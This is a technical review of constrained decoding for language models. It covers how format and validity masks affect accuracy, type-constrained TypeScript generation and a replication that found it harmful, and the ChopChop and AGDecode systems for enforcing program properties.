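Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask by giving the same prompt with and without the mask. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. Three recent proprietary models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, but nothing when it enforced JSON.

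Fan reports a far worse result for the same Haiku model. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in a mathematics collection fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's result may differ from that of Lee and colleagues because Fan used a long schema, with fields for the approach and for checking each step, and many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit. Haiku scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions account for only part of the loss.

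In Fan's most extreme case, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a tool call. It sent the call's arguments without writing out any reasoning first. A refund assistant that has to start with the payment call would likewise be unable to work out the amount in writing beforehand.

### The October 2026 study

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison with matched prompts. It used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten worked on the tasks, and the eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The tasks were school and competition mathematics and a puzzle called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names, or of eight in a harder version.

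The study distinguishes three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the structure but lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint also requires the answer to match what the task reveals about it, such as having exactly four letters or being a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts the reasoning, here by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

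Nguyen and colleagues first prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, a mask on the final answer cannot make the correct answer less likely, as long as the mask allows that answer. This follows from the second formula above, because every Z is at most 1 and dividing by Z cannot reduce a probability. The condition fails for checkers that reject valid answers, as some program checkers do.

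The proof is compatible with the distortion in the kettle example. The mask raised the probability of the correct reason, "faulty", from 0.09 to 0.10, so it did no harm by this measure. But it also raised the probability of the false reason from 0.009 to 0.90. Most of the model's failures had been invalid answers that the payment software would have rejected, and the mask turned them into valid but false answers that the software accepts.

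The experiments compared reasoning inside a JSON field, free reasoning followed by a JSON answer, and free reasoning from which Qwen3-32B extracted the answer. With the same JSON prompt, masking raised the school mathematics score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 17.6% to 63.4%. Free reasoning with unmasked extraction scored higher, at 72.9%, but that comparison changes the prompt and output format as well as the mask. In the matched comparisons, format and validity constraints together never lowered a model's average accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss from masking comes from unequal prompts and output formats.

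Reasoning inside JSON itself lowered accuracy. With masks in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.8% when it reasoned freely first, 12.4 points more than when it reasoned inside JSON. For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only 2 points. Fan also recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason before formatting, as did Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues' version starts the mask only after the model has finished reasoning and adds fewer than 15 tokens.

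To find out where the gains came from, the study added the constraints one at a time. These are some of the results for the four-name puzzle, in percent correct:

| Model and arrangement | No mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, free reasoning first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free reasoning first | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning in JSON | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
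| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning in JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

The format constraint helped only where models had been breaking the format, and strict scoring inflates some of those gains. The study counted correct JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, which a few lines of code could remove.

The validity constraint helped more consistently. Some of its corrections were also cosmetic, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene", but others changed the answer itself. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". Under the constraint, which required four letters, it answered "oyaa".

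The reasoning constraint raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on competition problems from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. The proof does not cover this case, because such a mask changes the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed.

In a small side experiment, the prompt asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering forbidden words, because the models mostly kept the right meaning. For the shop, the drop in accuracy is a reason to list the permitted refund reasons in the prompt as well as in the schema.

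The study has little bearing on complicated formats, because its schemas had at most two fields. It also tested no proprietary models and switched off the built-in thinking mode, which lets models reason before the visible answer. Outside the competition problems, the models always took the most probable token, so the experiments provide little evidence about how masking distorts random sampling. The study also did not test any of the repairs for that distortion.

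## Generating well-typed TypeScript, and a replication that found it did harm

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a mask does not harm the correct answer, but their proof does not cover checkers that reject valid answers, as checkers for program code often do. One such checker is for TypeScript, which adds type constraints to JavaScript, the main language of web pages. For example, if a programmer declares that a variable holds a number and then uses it as text, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, June 2025) presented the checker, which enforces these rules during generation, and reported that six models wrote better code with it. A year later, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same checker with the same models and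 found that they wrote worse code with it in nearly every setting.

### One unfinished call

Models make few mistakes in syntax, the rules of form that a grammar can express, such as matching brackets. In the TypeScript that Mündler and colleagues collected from their six models, only 6% of compilation errors were of this kind, and the other 94% came from failed type checks. Their main example is a function that should test whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

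```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The second line converts the text to a number and stores it as `num`. The built-in function `parseInt` reads a whole number from a piece of text, so its first argument has to be a string. The model could continue in any of these five ways:

| Continuation | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
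|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, and a program cannot call a number |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | The first argument is a number instead of a string |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | It turns the number into a string |

Without a checker, CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. A syntax checker would have accepted this code. With the type checker, the model wrote `.toString()` instead and completed the program correctly.

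The prefix can still be completed, like Nagy and colleagues' `1 + myString`, so the checker accepts it even though `num` has the wrong type for its position.

### Why a grammar cannot do this

A JSON engine such as XGrammar could not rule out the three middle continuations, because it uses a context-free grammar, which defines each part of a text independently of its surroundings. The grammar can require an expression between the brackets of `parseInt`, but `num` is an expression whatever its type. That type depends on a declaration elsewhere in the program, and the pushdown automaton that recognises the grammar uses its stack to record only which structures are still open. A developer could write a grammar for a fixed set of names, such as the fields of a tool call, but programs keep introducing new names.

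The TypeScript compiler tracks names and types, but it checks only complete programs. Code editors use other tools that can handle some unfinished code, for example to suggest what may follow a dot. According to the published code, eth-sri's *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), these tools cannot handle every partial program and do not predict whether a partial expression can still be completed to give the type required at that point. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote their own parser, in about 11,000 lines of Python.

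### The prefix automaton

The parser reads the program one character at a time and keeps a set of states. Each state is one possible reading of the text so far. After `let y`, for example, there are two, because the new variable may be called `y` or may have a longer name that starts with "y". With each state, the parser stores

- the names declared so far and their types;
- the expression in progress and its type;
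- the type that the current place requires;
- inside a function, whether every path so far has returned a value.

When the model proposes a token, the parser processes its characters in order. Each character moves a state to one or more successors or eliminates it. If no states remain, the parser rejects the token.

This test is reliable only if, from every state the automaton can reach, some further text leads to a complete, valid program. Mündler and colleagues call an automaton with this property a prefix automaton. They combine small prefix automata for numbers, strings, names and types into larger ones for expressions and statements. The automaton for names accepts exactly the names in the current list, so each declaration changes what the parser will accept afterwards.

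The stored information also lets the parser enforce rules about whole functions. In one task, DeepSeek Coder 33B had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor. It wrote a loop that returned the first divisor it found, then generated the function's closing brace. If the input is negative, this loop never runs and the function returns nothing, although it is declared to return a number. The parser rejected the brace because one path still lacked a return value, and the model added `return 1;`.

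### Searching for the required type

To decide whether `num` can still become a string, the parser searches a graph. The nodes are types, and each edge is an operation that turns a value of one type into a value of another. There are three kinds of operation: applying an operator such as `+`, calling a function, and using a dot to pick out a member, a value or function that belongs to the type. For the unfinished call, the search goes as follows:

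1. The search starts at `number`, the type of `num`, and its goal is `string`.
2. The member `.toString` leads from `number` to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. TypeScript writes this type as `() => string`.
3. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds and the parser allows `.toString`.

The search lets the parser accept some unfinished code that looks wrong. One of eth-sri's examples is `let x:number = "he`, which seems to assign a string to a number variable. The parser accepts it because the line could continue as `"hey".length`, which is a number. It rejects `let x:boolean = 1 < "hey" +` because `<` needs a number on its right, and no expression that starts with `"hey" +` can produce one.

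The general problem, called type inhabitation, is to decide whether any expression of the required type can be built from the available names. Even for the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language with little more than functions, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves every case quickly.

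In TypeScript the graph can also be infinite. Every value has a member function `valueOf` that returns the value itself. If `f` is a function, `f.valueOf` is a function that returns a function, `f.valueOf.valueOf` adds another layer, and so on. To make sure the search stops, Mündler and colleagues skip any type with more layers than both the start and the goal, unless it contains a basic type the search has not yet seen.

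This shortcut preserves soundness, because any route the search finds is real, but not completeness, because the search may miss a route and make the parser reject a valid program. Mündler and colleagues expect this to be rare, since programmers seldom use such deeply nested types.

### What the checker leaves out

Larger gaps come from TypeScript features that the parser does not support, including user-defined classes and types, most library imports, and calls to functions defined later in the program. The official compiler has about 427,000 lines of code, roughly 40 times as many as the parser. The parser also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript, because models often made errors when they omitted them.

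XGrammar prepares most of its masks in advance, but with type constraints the permitted tokens depend on every name and type in the program. Testing the whole vocabulary at each step was so slow that every task hit a five-minute limit. The software therefore samples a token first and checks only that one. If the parser rejects it, the software sets its probability to zero and samples again, which gives the same probabilities as a full mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the first token sampled at each step was acceptable 99.4% of the time. The median time per task still rose by 39% on one set of tasks and 52% on the other.

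Mündler and colleagues prove soundness for a simplified core language. For the extension to TypeScript, they rely on about 400 tests and on comparisons with the official compiler.

### The 2025 results

The six models had between 2 and 34 billion parameters. The study used 159 tasks from HumanEval and 384 from MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with tests for the finished code. The models wrote functions from a description, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. They had at most 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds per program.

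Because the parser covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without it. They kept the result if it compiled, and otherwise had the model write another version with the parser. This was meant to imitate a parser that supports the whole language.

For functions written from a description, compilation errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax checker would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. These are the results on MBPP for four of the models, in percent, without and with the checker:

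| Model | Writing | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.4 → 42.4 | 52.3 → 56.0 | 12.1 → 22.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.6 → 72.1 | 83.1 → 84.4 | 39.1 → 45.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 42.2 → 45.6 | 55.7 → 63.3 | 15.7 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.3 → 76.6 | 89.6 → 90.4 | 48.0 → 54.0 |

Across all models and both collections, the average relative gain was 3.5% in writing, 5.0% in translation and 37.0% in repair. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, up to 5.5% for the first two tasks and about 30% for repair. The gains in writing are small because most programs compiled without the checker. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, had 19 compilation errors in 384 programs. The checker reduced them to 13, and one more program passed its tests.

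Type checking also misses many mistakes. TypeScript gives ordinary whole and fractional numbers the same type, so it could not enforce even the shop's cents rule without a further check.

Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The parser steered it to `.toString`, and the model then added one text operation after another until it reached the limit.

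### The replication

Biagiola and colleagues used the same six models, parser and limits as the original study. They generated about 104,000 programs from descriptions, with and without the checker, and compared the results. They tested all six models on HumanEval, and the weakest and strongest, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, on MBPP as well. Each model attempted each problem ten times with the checker and ten times without it, at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0.1 the model nearly always takes the most probable one.

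That makes 24 combinations of model, task collection and temperature. More programs passed their tests without the checker in all 24, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. These are the results on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, in percent:

| Model | Correct, free | Correct, with checker | Compiled, free | Compiled, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
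| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

The type checker reduced the number of programs that compiled mainly because many programs were cut off before they were complete. Models almost never ran out of tokens or time without the checker, but with it Qwen2.5 32B did so on 3.5% of these tasks and Gemma 2 2B on 9.5% of the MBPP tasks. Apart from such cases, only 0.69% of programs written under the checker were invalid, so the parser came close to being sound.

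Unfinished programs explain only part of the harm. Of Qwen's loss of ten percentage points, 7.2 came from additional programs that did not compile and 2.8 from additional programs that compiled but still counted as failures. CodeLlama at temperature 1.0 is a clearer case. The checker raised the share of programs that compiled from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share that passed their tests was 39.4%, compared with 40.8% without the checker.

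### Why the two studies disagree

Randomness in token choice does not explain the disagreement. Mündler and colleagues used only temperature 1.0, but the loss in the replication persists there. At that temperature, the two studies report the following percentages of correct programs on MBPP:

| Model | 2025, free | 2025, checker after a failure | 2026, free | 2026, checker on every program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
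| Gemma 2 2B | 40.4 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 72.2 |

The two studies report similar results for free generation but different results with the parser, because they applied it to different programs. The 2025 procedure replaced only programs that did not compile. Those programs already passed no tests, so replacing them could not lower the score, however many valid programs the parser would have broken. Biagiola and colleagues had the parser check every program from the first token, so their score includes the valid programs it broke.

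A sound and complete checker would accept every token of a program that compiles, so it would never interfere with one. Keeping those programs therefore reasonably approximates the complete checker that Mündler and colleagues had in mind. The replication instead measures the incomplete checker they built, and the last column shows the results a developer would get by switching it on for every program.

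The 2025 procedure certainly could not have detected the harm. The inference that it accounts for the whole difference is strong, since almost everything else was the same. Biagiola and colleagues do not discuss the procedure, and Mündler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The published code comes with raw data from the free and constrained runs, so someone should be able to score the same programs with both procedures.

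A developer could also use the 2025 procedure unchanged, letting the model write freely, running the compiler, and turning on the checker only if compilation fails. This avoids the harm to valid programs. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the checker, because neither study tested whether a second unconstrained attempt would do as well. The replication also does not establish how the checker affects translation and repair, where Mündler and colleagues found their larger gains.

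### Valid programs that the checker rejects

Biagiola and colleagues explain the harm with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- the model language contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write;
- the target language contains the valid programs, here everything that the TypeScript compiler accepts;
- the constrained language contains the programs that the checker accepts.

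A sound checker allows only programs in the target language, and a complete checker allows all of them. The harm comes from programs that the model is likely to write and the compiler would accept, but the checker rejects. A sound but incomplete checker does no harm if the model would never have written the valid programs that the checker rejects.

The study calls the overlap between the three sets "alignment" and defines it as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. This use of the term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Nobody can compute the ratio for TypeScript, because there are infinitely many valid programs, so the study instead measures how many of the model's own programs the checker accepts.

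For this test, Biagiola and colleagues took all 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B had written for HumanEval without constraints. The parser rejected 982 of them, or 23%. This is direct evidence that the parser is incomplete and that its gaps affect ordinary code as well as rare constructions. Any developer can run the same test before adopting a checker, using only a sample of the model's output and the normal compiler.

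One of the rejected programs counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Its main loop contains a line like this:

```typescript
if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) {
```

The program calls `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this because the compiler reads the whole file before it checks the call, but the parser accepts only names that have already been declared, so it rejects `isPalindrome` at the capital P. When the parser constrains generation, the model has already written `is` and must complete it to a known name. It writes `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and later defines a helper called `isN`, which nothing calls. The result is well typed but no longer tests for palindromes. In other runs, the same forced change made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit.

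Biagiola and colleagues consider it impractical to support such calls token by token, because it may not be clear until much later whether a name was valid, and the software would then have to go back. The parser might instead accept the unknown name, record what type the function must have, and prevent the program from ending until a matching definition appears, as it already does with missing return values. But this more permissive checker would have to accept `parseInt(number` from the opening example, because the program could continue with `number()` and later define a function of that name that returns a string. It would also accept misspelt names, and the model would have to invent functions for them.

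The evidence that incompleteness caused the loss in TypeScript is good but indirect. The study does not break down the 982 rejections by cause, so it is unclear how many involve functions defined later rather than other gaps. No one extended the parser and measured the effect, either. Biagiola and colleagues calculated how probable each program was according to the model. At temperature 0.1, programs generated under the checker were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on an average of 22% of tasks, and more probable on only 2%. But even a correct mask forces a model to use less probable tokens whenever it removes a likely one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of incompleteness.

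### Training the model to suit the checker

If a checker rejects programs that a model tends to write, a developer can extend the checker or train the model to write other programs. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B this way. They chose the tasks, about a quarter of each collection, on which the parser had accepted fewer than 10% of the programs a model wrote without constraints. The model wrote eight programs at a time for a task. Each program earned a reward of 1 if the parser accepted it and 0 if not, whether or not it solved the task, and the training made rewarded programs more likely.

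After training, the parser accepted 92% of free programs on HumanEval, up from 72%, and 88% on MBPP, up from 73%. Far fewer programs ran out of tokens or time under the checker. The percentages of correct programs changed as follows:

| Model and tasks | Free | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 → 48.5 | 44.9 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 82.0 | 72.3 → 77.6 |
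| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 76.3 |

Training recovered at least about half of Qwen's loss. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap closed mainly because unconstrained generation got worse. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs whether or not they were correct. The checker never made a model perform better than it did without one.

The improvement supports their explanation, but some of it, about three percentage points for Qwen on HumanEval, came from fewer parser crashes. These crashes are faults in this particular software, and fixing them would not make the parser more complete. The test tasks also included the training tasks, so it is uncertain how well the trained models would do on new tasks.

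### A complete checker, and four incomplete ones

The strongest evidence comes from a simpler language, TOML, a format for configuration files with lines such as `port = 8080`. Its syntax is simple enough for a complete grammar, and Biagiola and colleagues could remove features from a complete checker one at a time. They adapted 100 tasks in which a model has to produce a document from a schema and instructions, and ran each model ten times on every task at temperature 0.1.

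The four incomplete versions forbade comments, dotted names such as `a.b.c`, all optional spaces, or only the space before the equals sign. None of these restrictions limits what data a document can hold. A model can write `port=8080` instead of `port = 8080`, and a program that reads the file gets the same value. The table shows the percentage of documents that matched the reference solution exactly:

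| Checker | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted names | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete checker helped the smallest model a lot, because about 41% of the documents it generated without constraints were invalid. The gain for Qwen2.5 32B was small but statistically significant. About two thirds of that model's invalid documents used the same name twice, which a grammar cannot prevent. The largest model made almost no syntax errors, so the checker had little to correct.

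Forbidding comments or dotted names did no harm, presumably because the models could easily do without them in these tasks. But forbidding a single space reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. The grammars differed only in that space, so this comparison isolates the effect of incompleteness, which the TypeScript experiments do not. Nearly all of the failures were documents that the model did not finish within 512 tokens and 60 seconds. Most of the largest model's unfinished documents hit the time limit, so slow checking may have contributed, and faster hardware might make the drop smaller.

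The reason one space matters so much is still conjecture. Biagiola and colleagues suggest that models treat spacing as meaningful even when the software that reads the file ignores it. The cause could also be mechanical. After `port`, the model's most likely next token is probably a space followed by an equals sign. If the checker forbids that token, the model may add letters to the name instead, and the same thing can happen at the next step.

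The results are also evidence against using the overlap between the three languages to predict harm. The checker that bans all optional spaces is stricter than the one that bans a space before the equals sign, so it has the smaller overlap. But it did less damage for two of the three models.

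## Declaring other program properties: ChopChop and AGDecode

Mündler and colleagues' parser enforces only type correctness in TypeScript, so a developer who wanted to forbid division by zero would have to write another parser. ChopChop, by Nagy and colleagues, and AGDecode, which Maghera, Arya and colleagues introduced in *AGDECODE* (2026), let the user declare the property by writing a grammar and a rule. General software then works out which tokens can still lead to a program that satisfies the rule.

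### One object for all completions

In ChopChop's introductory example, a model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, such as `5+7`. The prefix `1+2` is still usable because the 2 may be the start of a longer number, as in `1+221`. But if the model adds another plus sign, the 2 is complete, and no later text can make it odd.

To detect this, ChopChop has to consider infinitely many completions. It represents each one as a syntax tree, which records how a program is built from its parts, and calls a set of such trees a program space. The space for `1+2`, here called S, has three parts:

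| Part of S | Examples | What remains without even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | `1+2` | Nothing |
| 1 + a longer number that starts with 2 | `1+20`, `1+221` | Sums whose second number ends in an odd digit |
| A member of S + any number | `1+2+5`, `1+21+3` | A remaining member of S + an odd number |

The last row defines S in terms of itself. It covers `1+21+3` because `1+21` is in S, then `1+21+3+7` because `1+21+3` is in S, and so on. In memory, this row holds a link back to S, so a small object can represent an infinite set.

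The user declares the rule as one or more pruning functions. Each takes a program space and returns the part that satisfies the rule, or an approximation of it. The function that removes even numbers has four cases:

- An empty space stays empty.
- For a union of spaces, the function prunes each of them.
- For a set of numbers, it keeps those that end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.
- For a sum, it prunes both sides.

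Another function keeps the sums with an even total, in which both sides are even or both are odd. The user can apply both functions in sequence. When a function follows the link back to a space it is already pruning, the software inserts a link to the result, because expanding the space again would never end.

The decoder then checks whether any program is left. ChopChop first assumes that every space is empty, then tests each one. A set of numbers is non-empty if it has a member, a sum is non-empty if both its sides are, and a union is non-empty if any of its parts is. ChopChop repeats these tests until no result changes. For `1+2`, the middle row still contains `1+21`, so the prefix passes. For `1+2+`, every tree contains the number 2, so no program is left and the decoder rejects the plus sign.

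ChopChop also tests the finished program directly, so a pruning function that removes too little cannot let an invalid program through.

### Equivalent programs and well-typed programs

Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce two properties. One is equivalence to a given program. The model receives a short program in a small functional language and must restructure it, for example by naming a repeated calculation. The user supplies rewrite rules, such as one that turns x + y into y + x. A software library applies them repeatedly to build an e-graph, a compact store of programs that the rules can produce from the original. The pruning function keeps only programs in this store.

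The other property is type correctness in a small subset of TypeScript that has loops and functions but no arrays or strings. The pruning function deliberately keeps some ill-typed programs, because no finite program space can represent exactly the well-typed ones.

The study used DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and the 7B and 13B versions of CodeLlama, each at five temperatures and with 150 seconds per program. There were 10 restructuring tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks, which makes 150 and 1,080 runs per method. In one version of the restructuring tasks, the prompt told the model to put code-block markers around its program, so that surrounding chat would not count as a failure. These are the shares of successful runs:

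| Method | Restructuring | Restructuring, with markers | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| Grammar only | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| ChopChop | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Mündler and colleagues' parser | not applicable | not applicable | 96% |

Enforcing the grammar alone helped little on the restructuring tasks because the grammar accepts ordinary English. In this language, a function name followed by its arguments is a valid program, so "Here is an equivalent refactored version" counts as a call to `Here` with five arguments. ChopChop rejects this sentence because no program with those names is equivalent to the original.

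On the TypeScript tasks, success means only that the program compiled. The grammar lowered the success rate because it covers little of the language and blocks valid programs outside that part. ChopChop uses the same grammar, and Nagy and colleagues attribute the specialised parser's higher score to its wider coverage.

Some errors become visible too late for the model to recover. Constrained only by the grammar, CodeLlama 7B declared a constant called `divisors` and then tried to reduce it in a loop. ChopChop would allow the declaration, which is valid in itself, and block the later assignment. Nagy and colleagues report that models usually cannot resolve such a conflict. At best they add useless code such as comments, and at worst they nest arithmetic so deeply that the checker runs out of time.

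ChopChop's checking added between 49 and 233 milliseconds per token in all but one setting, where it added 564. CodeLlama 13B took 81 milliseconds to generate a token on the same hardware, and TypeScript checking added at least 107, more than doubling the total time. ChopChop is written in unoptimised Python and spends much of this time on plain syntax errors, which a fast grammar engine could remove first.

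### Attribute grammars

In AGDecode, the user declares the rule as an attribute grammar, a notation Donald Knuth introduced in 1968. An attribute grammar extends an ordinary grammar by attaching values, called attributes, to each part of the parse tree and specifying how to compute them.

Take a language with whole numbers, decimals, strings and addition. Every expression E has one attribute, its type:

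```
E → whole number      type(E) = Int
E → decimal           type(E) = Float
E → string            type(E) = String
E → E1 + E2           type(E) = combine(type(E1), type(E2))
```

The function `combine` returns Int for two whole numbers, Float for any other pair of numbers, and Invalid for everything else. For the expression `(5 + 2.3) + "oops"`, the calculation runs from the inside out:

1. The number 5 has type Int and 2.3 has type Float, so the sum in brackets has type Float.
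2. `combine(Float, String)` is Invalid, so the whole expression is invalid.

Types pass up the tree from the parts to the whole, but other attributes pass down it. If the language has variables, the type of `price + 2` depends on how the program declared `price`, so the attribute grammar passes a table of declared names and their types down to every expression.

### An unfinished tree

Suppose the model has written `str foo = `, the start of a declaration of a string variable. AGDecode builds the tree as far as it can and leaves a hole where the expression will go. The rule for declarations requires the hole to have type String. Five kinds of expression could fill it:

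| Expression | Possible types | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| String | String | Yes |
| Whole number | Int | No |
| Decimal | Float | No |
| Variable | Its declared type | No, because the program has no variables yet |
| Sum | Int, Float or Invalid | No |

Only a string fits, so the decoder can reject a digit immediately. If the model writes `"bar"`, the hole can only contain that string or a sum that begins with it. No sum has type String, so the decoder can now reject a plus sign.

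A sum may contain further sums, so no software could list every possible filling. AGDecode instead translates the grammar into constrained Horn clauses, which are logical statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". The clause for addition is roughly:

*If E1 can have type t1, E2 can have type t2, and combine(t1, t2) = t, then E1 + E2 can have type t.*

E1 may itself be a sum, to which the same clause applies, so a finite list of clauses can describe infinitely many expressions. AGDecode uses Z3, an existing solver, to check the clauses and determine whether the holes can be filled so that the whole program is valid. The user does not have to specify how to search for a way to fill them.

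### Unchecked memory and division in C

Maghera and colleagues tested AGDecode on C, a language that leaves many safety checks to the programmer. They declared rules against dividing by zero, using a null pointer (an address that leads to no memory), and using a variable before it has a value. All three are undefined behaviour, which means that the language places no limits on what the program does next. This unfinished function breaks two of the rules:

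```c
void foo(int num) {
  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` requests memory and returns its address, or NULL if the request fails. The last line divides 16 by the input and stores the result at that address. All the types are correct, so a type checker would accept the code.

AGDecode's rule for division requires a nonzero divisor, and its rule for using an address requires that the address is not NULL. The solver has to prove that both conditions hold in every possible run, but the function does not rule out `malloc` returning NULL or `num` being 0. Later code cannot prevent either error because it runs afterward, so the decoder has to block the use of `x` and the division by `num`.

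If the model had inserted a check before the last line, both uses would be allowed:

```c
  if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;
```

The function now gets past this line only if `x` is not NULL and `num` is not 0, so both conditions hold.

People can easily misjudge such paths. In another example from the paper, a function sets `a` to 0, returns if `a` is less than 1, and then divides by `a`. The function always returns before reaching the division, but Maghera and colleagues present the division as an error.

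### When the solver answers "unknown"

A solver cannot settle every question and sometimes answers "unknown". According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for a similar solver, cvc5, this can happen because the solver's method cannot decide every problem of that kind or because the solver reached a limit on time or another resource. AGDecode's experiments allowed five seconds per query.

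The decoder can treat an undecided token in two ways:

- It can reject the token. Everything it accepts then has a proof, but it also loses valid programs whose proofs take too long, which risks the kind of harm that Biagiola and colleagues found with TypeScript.
- It can accept the token and check again later. Every query covers the whole prefix, so a later success also clears the undecided tokens. A later failure means that at least one of them may have been wrong, and the software has to go back and find out which.

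Waiting often helps because an unfinished expression can be harder to check than a finished one. After `arr[i`, the index could be the variable `i`, a longer name or any calculation that begins with either. Once the model has completed the statement, the index is fixed and the solver's query is simple. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement.

The experiments used the second option, but the prototype cannot backtrack. When a later query fails, the model must keep whatever it generated while the solver was undecided. The prototype can therefore let unsafe code into a prefix and has no way to recover a valid program afterwards, so it does not provide the full guarantee.

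### Results for C, and the proofs

The experiments used CodeLlama 13B at three temperatures on 77 programming tasks that involve memory access. The prompt also told the model to write memory-safe code and to check pointers before using them. Across the three temperatures, the solver received 11,804 queries:

| Result | Share of queries | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Token rejected | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
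| Token accepted | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer within the limit | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

The solver found most errors almost at once but took more than a second to approve a typical valid token. Between 35% and 45% of the tokens the decoder let through had no proof at the time, and the stricter option would have rejected them all. According to the abstract, the overhead is modest at regular program boundaries, but according to the discussion of limitations, checking every token is mostly infeasible.

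There is much less evidence that AGDecode produces safe programs. The paper does not report how many programs were complete, safe or correct, and it does not compare them with unconstrained output. It shows one excerpt in which the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer is NULL, and later used `arr[`. When Maghera and colleagues removed the assertion, the checker correctly rejected the bracket.

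The timing data also suggest that many programs remained unfinished. If each accepted token corresponds to one query, the data contain only 26 to 34 accepted tokens per task, and the excerpt alone appears to be longer than that. Maghera and colleagues do report one common dead end. After writing the `*` of `*arr`, a model needs a pointer that is known to be safe, and in almost all cases it had none. If the decoder instead rejects `arr[`, the model can still turn `arr` into the check `arr == NULL`.

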